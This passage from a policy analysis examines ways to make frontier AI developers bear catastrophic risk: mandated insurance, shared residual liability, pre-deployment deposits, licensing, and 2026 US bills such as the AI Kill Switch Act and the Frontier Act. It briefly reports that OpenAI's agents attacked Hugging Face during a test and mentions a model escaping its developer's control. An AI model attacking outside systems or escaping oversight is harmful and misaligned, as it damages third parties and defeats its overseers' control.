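A company gains little by insuring itself against damages it could never pay, so the law would have to require the cover. Suppose each developer in the running example must carry $30 billion of it. A fair premium, meaning one that just pays for the insurer's expected claims, is 2% of the cover without the precaution ($600 million a year) and 1% with it ($300 million). The precaution therefore saves $300 million in premiums. If only half of all accidents lead to a successful claim, it saves $150 million, which is still more than it costs. With less cover, it saves less:

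| Required cover | Premium saved if every accident leads to a claim | Premium saved if half do |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million |

All of these savings depend on the insurer knowing whether the developer has taken the precaution. An insurer that can't tell will charge the same premium either way.

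Insurance can even lead a careful company to drop its precautions. A developer with $50 billion and no insurance would buy the precaution, because it saves $500 million a year in expected damages. If the same developer has $45 billion of cover at a flat premium, only $5 billion of its own money is at stake. The precaution then saves the developer only $50 million a year, so the developer stops paying for it. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

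### When insurers make their customers safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which might profit if the law required more insurance. He says the company did not fund the research.

Trout starts with how wrong a company's incentives already are, because an insurer has little to correct when customers can judge a product's safety and much more when accidents are rare, enormous and harm outsiders. Founders who have never lived through a disaster tend to underestimate the chance of one, and the company that builds a dangerous system fastest is probably the one that underestimates the danger most. An established insurer has paid for catastrophes before, so it has reason to put the chance higher.

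He then looks at whether the insurer has the means and the motive to reduce the risk. Insurers can inspect a customer, set its premium by what they find, make it pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover it until it takes basic precautions. Some American car insurers went further and tested how well cars withstood crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

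Insurers rarely take this much trouble over a small policy. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Competition can also discourage the effort, because an insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may then lose that customer to a cheaper competitor that did none of the teaching. A specialised insurer with no competitors avoids this problem. A mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers, has the most direct interest in preventing losses because any money left over goes back to them.

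Trout therefore proposes a law that would require only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, each for about $2 billion or more, and only against named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude harm from biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Nor could a developer use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the parent would still bear the loss and no outsider would examine the risk. Trout expects that ordinary insurers would mostly refuse to provide more than $500 million of cover, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten that the state will otherwise force insurers to set up a joint pool, which would charge more.

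He thinks a broader requirement would achieve much less. If thousands of companies had to carry $100 million in insurance for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete for the new business with low prices and learn the risks only from later claims. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it.

Insurance cover of $2 billion is small compared with a $50 billion accident. In the running example, the precaution cuts the premium by $20 million and saves the developer with $8 billion another $80 million on its own assets. Together these savings only just match the cost of the precaution, so the insurer would have to require it as a condition of cover. The law could not simply require $30 billion of cover, because Trout estimates that the most any company can buy is about $20 billion.

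Because of that ceiling, insurance does little about losses too large for a developer to pay, the problem it seems best suited to. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay a $20 billion bill themselves, and no insurer would sell them enough cover for the losses they couldn't pay. Trout accepts this, and bases his case for insuring these companies on other problems, such as overconfidence, racing and neglected safety research. For disasters too large for private insurers, he suggests that the government insure developers and charge them according to their risk. If a disaster would leave nobody to compensate, there would be no payout, so the premium would in effect be a tax on risk.

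### The record of insurers as regulators

The best evidence for Trout's argument comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and adjusts the premium according to a safety rating. Its ratings agree fairly well with those of the government regulator and of INPO, the operators' own inspection body. In 1981, researchers inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The estimate in the main government-commissioned study was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

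Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001 they usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger reasonably well with little data, but fail badly if they have not thought of it. He adds that governments did not foresee the attacks either.

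Pollution insurance gives some support to his preference for covering only catastrophes. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have made some companies less careful, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced both.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and criminals adapt to each new defence. Trout reports objections from the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers or failed to work together on prevention. Some helped customers avoid liability through token compliance or by hiding information.

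Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the lessons of cyber insurance to AI. They found that cyber insurers struggle to tell how well a particular company protects itself, so premiums depend largely on the company's size and line of business. Insurers also supply lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach from coming out, which lowers the damages but can leave everyone, including the customer, ignorant of what went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI, where a particular company's risk is even harder to price.

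Trout replies that an insurer can demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use a second login check. Even a crude premium based on size makes a developer pay more as it grows, which discourages reckless expansion. He also wants strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, so a company gains less by hiding evidence of it.

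The first reply works for the precaution in the running example, which everyone already knows about. It works less well for frontier AI in general, which has few tests as settled as a login check. If the premium were based on size, the developer would pay the same with or without the precaution, so it might do less but would have no reason to be more careful. In 2017, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of what they took in, even though one attack alone cost them $3 billion. Those profits show that they priced the market as a whole correctly, but are little evidence that their customers became safer.

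### What insurers cover and exclude

In late 2025, most business insurance did not mention AI. A developer's professional errors policy might pay if its AI agent gave a client false information or introduced a bug, and its general liability policy might pay if AI inside a machine injured someone. A few cyber policies might also pay. According to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright breaches.

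As claims mounted, more insurers began writing AI exclusions into their policies, and Verisk, which supplies the industry with standard wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. Trout gathered from insurers that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. By comparison, the owner of a single-reactor nuclear site pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.2%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Nuclear premiums are lower partly because insurers have observed reactors for decades.

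### Making rivals pay

A mutual insurer owned by five developers would pay claims largely with their own money, so each would have a stake in how careful the others were. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes creating that stake by law. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman took the idea from American state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a member that has failed.

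Suppose the developer with $8 billion causes the $50 billion accident, and its four rivals are rich enough to pay the rest. They owe $42 billion, or $10.5 billion each if split equally. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is therefore worth $105 million a year to each rival. Any one of them could pay the full $100 million for the developer's precaution and still be better off. They could probably pay less, because the precaution is worth $80 million to the developer, which needs only another $20 million to cover its cost.

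Rivals would therefore have good reason to ask what the weakest developer was doing, and they might share safety tools with it or insist on an audit. In the earlier calculation, a binding agreement that everyone take the precaution became attractive once a rival's accident cost each developer more than $2 billion. Shared liability would raise that cost well above $2 billion.

It would also charge a careful developer for an accident it did nothing to cause. Friedman would reduce that developer's share by dividing the bill in proportion to each developer's riskiness. If one of the four rivals has taken the precaution, and the law counts it as half as risky as the others, it pays $6 billion and they pay $12 billion each.

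Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and revenue. By those measures, a large, careful developer might pay more than a small, careless one. Safer companies would owe less, as Friedman says they would, only if the formula counted precautions that somebody had verified.

Even with a good formula, careful developers would pay something. Otherwise the victims would bear the loss, and they had less chance than any developer to prevent it. The scheme is also fairer than the American government's fee on all chemical producers to clean up old waste dumps, because the developer that caused the harm pays first and its rivals know in advance that they may have to pay. The unfairness is greater if rivals can see the danger but do nothing about it because they have no means to. If they jointly refused to deal with a reckless developer, they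 could be sued under antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful, but would add an explicit exemption to be sure. Officials of both parties opposed that idea in 2026.

Moral hazard depends on when the rivals start to pay. If the culprit must first spend everything it has, the scheme doesn't make it less careful. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or transfer its staff and models to less scrupulous owners. He considers letting rivals pay earlier, perhaps through loans that the culprit must repay. If they started paying after the first $4 billion and were never repaid, the precaution would be worth only $40 million to the developer with $8 billion.

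The scheme also fails if courts seldom find the culprit liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Damages can also exceed what the whole industry is able to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A bill of that size could bankrupt every developer, including those best placed to prevent the next disaster.

### The nuclear pool

American reactor owners have had a version of shared liability for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when power companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out what would be available to the public after an accident at one large reactor:

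| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of that plant, from premiums its owner has paid | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No set amount |

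Owners pay into the pool only after an accident has exhausted the first layer. They pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the pool would need almost seven years to collect the full sum. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* gives the first layer's $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so it is not renewed after each accident.

No accident has ever required money from the pool. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The act also spares victims much of the usual argument in court. The plant's owner must accept all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of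 radiation it must give up most of its legal defences.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against or pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters say the act guarantees victims money they might otherwise get late or not at all, at little cost to taxpayers.

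Both sides are partly right, because they compare the act with different alternatives. The cap saves owners a large insurance bill compared with unlimited liability that they could pay, but victims do much better with the pool than they would with claims against one bankrupt power company. A legislature could keep the pool and drop the cap, so that an owner with money left would have to keep paying, but the industry says it would not build new reactors on those terms.

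An AI pool would have far fewer members. To raise the same $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. A precaution at one of them would be worth $30 million a year to each of the five, or $150 million in all. So the five would want everyone to take the $100 million precaution, but none would take it alone. The developer that causes the harm pays no more into the pool than the others, so it has less reason to be careful than under Friedman's scheme.

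Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a very expensive reactor, and insurers, INPO and the government all inspect their plants. A developer might keep its computers and models after an accident, and the pool by itself would not provide any inspections. Copying the dollar limits without the inspections would mostly compensate victims and do little to prevent accidents.

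### A deposit before deployment

The measures discussed so far all depend on somebody paying after the harm. After human extinction there would be no court to impose a fine and nobody to receive it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore proposes that a developer hand over money before it deploys an advanced system. An independent custodian could hold the money in escrow, or the developer could put it into a separate legal entity through a catastrophe bond. The developer would get the money back once the system had proved safe, but would lose it if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

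The penalty can work because it punishes something people can observe while they are still alive. It also changes the paper's two-player race. A shared catastrophe does not affect the players' choice between leading and following, but the deposit makes waiting more attractive because only the player that deploys can lose it.

*Strategic Preemption* concludes that the deposit should be twice the loss *D* that a catastrophe would cause each player, or $2,000 billion in the earlier numerical example. But its formula multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, the chance that the system is unsafe, as if the developer lost the money only in that case. Under the paper's rule, a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose the deposit, so 2(1 − π)*D* is enough. That is $200 billion when the system has a 90% chance of being safe. With either deposit, the value above which a player would rather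 lead than follow rises from $11 billion to $233 billion, the point at which the two players together expect to gain.

No company is likely to lock up $200 billion either. The paper accepts that the full deposit is out of reach but argues that a smaller one would still help. The size needed to deter a developer from skipping the certificate depends on how much it would gain and how likely it is to be caught. In the running example, where the certificate would require the precaution, a developer that skips both saves $100 million a year, leaving aside its own losses from an accident. A deposit slightly larger than that is enough if the developer is sure to be caught, and one of just over $1 billion is enough if the chance is one in ten. A developer with $8 billion could afford either deposit, though it could not pay for the $50 billion accident.

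The deposit must be much larger in the race model because the winner takes almost everything. A developer that expects to dominate the world economy may decide that winning is worth losing its deposit. *Strategic Preemption* accepts this objection and recommends combining the deposit with an agreement to share the winner's gains.

Requiring a deposit of this kind is close to requiring a licence. Under both, somebody must decide which systems need approval, what tests they must pass and who may certify the results. A licensing authority could forbid a developer to deploy a system, but a developer willing to lose its deposit could still deploy. This difference matters less as the deposit grows, and a law that also made uncertified deployment illegal would be a licensing law that required a deposit.

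A deposit would cost even careful developers money. If a company could earn five percentage points more by investing elsewhere, a $1 billion deposit would cost it $50 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but it might keep a start-up out of the market. A bad certificate is a greater danger, because a developer that passed an inadequate test would still qualify to keep its money.

A deposit tied to deployment can also miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so such a deposit would have stayed in the custodian's account. To cover an accident like that one, the rule would have to apply to training and testing as well, and somebody would have to approve how a developer contains an unfinished model.

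## What do advance rules and licences add, and what do they cost?

A state that can judge whether a developer deserves its deposit back can also give the developer direct orders and fine it for disobeying, even if no accident follows. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation.

In the running example, a rule would require the developer to buy the $100 million precaution. Strict liability already makes the precaution worth $80 million a year to the developer with $8 billion, so a fine of slightly more than $20 million a year for skipping it would be enough if the state always noticed. Without liability, the fine would have to exceed $100 million a year. (Both figures leave out the developer's own loss from an accident.) However, officials must know in advance which precaution to require.

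### From publishing a plan to asking permission

Advance regulation takes at least five forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | What the developer must do | Who must prove what | What the authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, test results and incidents | The authority must prove that a report is missing or false | Whether the reports are true |
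| Conduct standard | Take particular precautions, or "reasonable" ones | The authority must prove that the developer fell short | Which precautions are worth their cost |
| Mandatory testing | Test each model, or let outsiders test it | The authority must prove that a test did not happen | Which tests would reveal the danger |
| Power to block a release | Stop when ordered to | The authority must prove that this model is too dangerous | How dangerous the model is, before it does harm |
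| Licensing | Wait for permission | The developer must prove that its model is safe enough | How much proof is enough |

Disclosure rules require the least knowledge from officials, but they depend on readers to act on what they learn. A developer in the running example could skip the precaution, which a conduct standard would require, and truthfully report having done so. Its customers might not mind, since nearly all the harm would fall on other people.

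Mandatory testing produces information needed for stronger rules, such as licensing. MeriTalk reported that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced models before deploying them. According to the text on congress.wiki, the test results would then inform a plan for permanent oversight, which would recommend standards and licensing requirements.

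Licensing moves the burden of proof from the authority to the developer. Suppose tests cannot settle whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. An authority that can only block releases could not prove the danger, so the developer could go ahead, but under licensing the developer would have to wait because it could not prove the model safe.

Whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to delay a safe one depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm, and delaying a safe one by six months would cost the public $1 billion. If six months is long enough to find and fix any fault, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If the model could do at most $2 billion of harm, the chance would have to exceed one in three. Licensing therefore makes much more sense for a few very capable models than for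 AI in general.

Licensing also requires tests that an applicant can pass or fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A licensing authority set up today might have to refuse nearly every application or accept weak evidence.

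### Why rules and lawsuits can work better together

Liability and regulation fail for different reasons, so each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Shavell (1983) worked out how to combine them in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. His model includes all four of his determinants except administrative cost.

In the model, each firm knows the harm *h* that it could cause, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across all firms. A firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p(x)*. It has assets *y*, and its victims sue with probability *q*. Under liability alone, the firm minimises *x + p(x)q* × min(*h*, *y*), so it takes too little care if its victims might not sue or if it cannot pay for all the harm. Under regulation alone, the regulator must set one standard for every firm, and the best standard is the one that suits the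 average harm. The least dangerous firms then spend too much and the most dangerous too little. When both apply, each firm spends the larger of the standard and the amount it would spend under liability alone.

Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. An extra dollar of care cuts the chance of an accident by about a tenth. Ideally, the least dangerous firm would spend $69 and the most dangerous $92. A regulator acting alone would make everyone spend $86.12. With liability as well, the best standard depends on how well liability works:

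| Firms' assets and chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

At $70, the standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. Fear of lawsuits already makes the others spend more, so the regulator no longer has to make firms that could do little or no harm spend $86.12. If firms have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, fear of lawsuits never makes them spend more than about $80. Only the standard can then make them spend more, and adding liability achieves nothing.

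An AI catastrophe is like this last case because liability deters it so poorly. Shavell's result therefore supports combining a modest standard with liability for harms that developers can pay for, such as most break-ins by AI agents, but it doesn't support relying on that combination to prevent catastrophes.

A regulator may know more about frontier AI developers than the model assumes, because an agency that supervises five developers can learn about each of them. But the model also assumes that everyone knows how much a given amount of care reduces the risk, and nobody knows that for the most capable AI systems.

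In an extension of the model, Shavell assumes that the regulator, but not the firms, knows the size of an extra harm common to all of them. With liability in force, the best standard is zero if this extra harm is zero, $70 if it is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. A government whose intelligence services know which weapons terrorists are trying to build might have this advantage over AI developers.

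Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine liability with regulation even when firms can pay and victims always sue. Under negligence, a firm has to guess how much care a court will later demand. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is only an 8% chance that a court would call it careless for skipping the precaution. The expected cost of skipping it is then 8% of $1 billion, or $80 million, which is less than the price of the precaution.

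Uncertainty can also lead to too much care. Suppose the developer has bought the precaution and considers another that costs $200 million a year and prevents only $50 million of expected harm. If the developer thinks a court is as likely as not to demand this one too, it can expect to pay $250 million in damages without it, so it buys the second precaution.

Kolstad and his co-authors concluded that relying on negligence liability alone is inefficient and that an advance rule can correct this. They also concluded that the rule should require less than the ideal amount of care, because liability leads companies to take more. A rule requiring the $100 million precaution would settle the first case but not the second, because American courts can normally find a company careless even if it obeyed every regulation.

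### What other regulators have achieved

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident, when things would probably have improved anyway. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace-safety agency had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000.

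This is good evidence that public enforcement can change behaviour at a reasonable cost. But the inspectors enforced rules about known hazards, such as unguarded machines, and injuries were common enough to measure. An AI inspector would have to judge precautions against events that may never have happened.

Drug approval is closer to what advocates of AI licensing have in mind. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The application would have taken effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 cases are known in the United States, where doctors had handed it out in trials. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies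 to get the FDA's permission before selling a new drug. They also had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The law may not have caused the whole drop, because the number was already falling and also fell in other countries.

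Later research on faster reviews gives a clearer idea of the harm delay does. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide by set deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers seems to be a better way to reduce delay than putting more pressure on the existing ones.

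A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and the harm stops when patients stop taking it, but nobody can withdraw an AI model that strangers have already copied. That is a reason for more caution about releasing a model. On the other hand, drug companies can test on thousands of patients before approval, while AI developers have no comparable way to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

Aircraft certification shows how a licence can fail. No airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly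 pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

A House transportation committee investigation (2020) found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, which he considered catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA and answered the question reported possible undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

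So Boeing had the burden of proof, but it also employed many of the people who judged the proof. AI regulators would face even more pressure to delegate, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

### The case against licensing AI

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit, which economists call capture. When Altman asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models, many critics saw an attempt to keep competitors out. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies with access to the best models.

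In September 2026, President Trump was puzzled by the AI industry's calls for rules and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stigler would answer that AI leaders expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more than their own companies, as a fixed cost of $100 million a year would.

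Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a draft statute that a patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train and release models burdens start-ups and open-source communities in particular. He proposes national rules instead.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the Frontier Act, a House bill, defends it on the grounds that it covers only a handful of developers. But when protection depends on the weakest link, that link may be a small company the law exempts.

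Capture can also produce rules that are too weak for everybody. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement calling the Frontier Act's predecessor "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws. Exempting small companies does not reduce this danger. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to have the government set standards instead of the companies, require independent audits, and let states keep the right to go further (ARI 2026).

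Senator Rand Paul worries that Congress will write rules for a technology it does not understand. When Senator John Kennedy tried to rush through a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable. A law could set the goal and let an agency update the technical requirements, but Congress would have to trust the agency with more power.

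The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). As training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build a given model without anyone's permission. Licensing would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but could not prevent it. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare.

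Falling costs also affect the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $110 million to train today would fall below a $100 million threshold within two months. Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk, because the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing. Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that computing power is a useful first filter, since officials can measure it before training begins, but that regulators should then look at what a model can do.

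### What Washington's proposals would let the government stop

In early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for regulating frontier AI but had passed none of them. Most would combine disclosure and outside evaluation with an emergency power to stop a model:

| Proposal | What the government could stop | On what showing | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate duty-of-care draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Release of certain models | The model is unsafe; the company may go to court | No published text |
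| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Development, deployment or internal use | The commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Operation of a system offered to others | A serious incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a model | A judge finds a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Privately circulated draft |
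| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Dangerous models | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline only |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Any company without a charter, and release of high-risk systems | None: the developer needs approval first | Framework only |

Only Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is a full licensing scheme. A new authority would approve smaller AI companies, but those worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Requiring a charter from Congress would invite the capture that critics of licensing fear, because a large company's survival would depend on its standing with politicians.

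The other proposals differ in whether the government or the company has to go to court. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate draft would also let the government act first, and the company could challenge the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. A developer could presumably keep its model running while the judge decided, which is a serious weakness if the danger is imminent.

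Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No incident the leading laboratories had disclosed came near the draft's thresholds. A judge could act on a foreseeable risk without waiting for such damage, but would have to decide how likely the damage must be.

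In the running example, the careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. That harm is far more than $1 billion, but on any given day nobody could say that an accident was about to happen. An official whose emergency power covered only imminent danger would probably never order the $100 million precaution. A duty to take reasonable precautions suits this case better. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Senate draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof of such precautions and send auditors to test products, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

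The emergency powers are vague too. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, points out that "serious and immediate danger" is a judgement, not a measurement. Whoever holds the power may have to decide under great pressure, without knowing how much evidence is enough.

### What the kill switch would miss

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to be able to shut these systems down and would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Ignoring such an order could cost a developer $20 million a day. Other breaches could cost $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, much more than the precaution costs in the running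 example.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. In his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, Lieu presented the attack as proof that AI systems which act on their own need mandatory safeguards. But the bill might not have covered the attack, which involved an unreleased model under test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

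The Frontier Act reaches further because it also covers development and internal use. Amodei's outline of 30 November would apply earlier still, requiring developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. Representative Greg Casar replied that only a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control would be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

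### Federal floors and ceilings

The sponsors disagree most about state laws. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, making the federal rules a floor. Her version would also cover AI systems that help to build their successors, and add penalties for near misses. On the same day, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also set a floor and impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

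The best argument for a federal ceiling is that a single national rule is cheaper for companies to follow. But Shavell's case for a modest standard depends on something else making the most dangerous firms do more. Lawsuits can't do that when the harm would be catastrophic, and a low federal ceiling would block stricter state rules, one of the few other sources of pressure.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company has a financial interest in the details because it would have to obey them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks in June. That gives it a reason to want strict limits on who can stop a model. Its draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.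 That condition is sensible, but an evaluator hoping for another contract could still feel some of the pressure that Boeing's employees described.

The politicians have interests of their own. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which would gain power under the Senate draft. Jayapal represents Amazon's home district, although her plan would hurt Amazon by forbidding companies to own both AI systems and the computing infrastructure behind them. Obernolte promises that his bill will keep the United States ahead in AI as well as protect the public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

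### After the midterm elections

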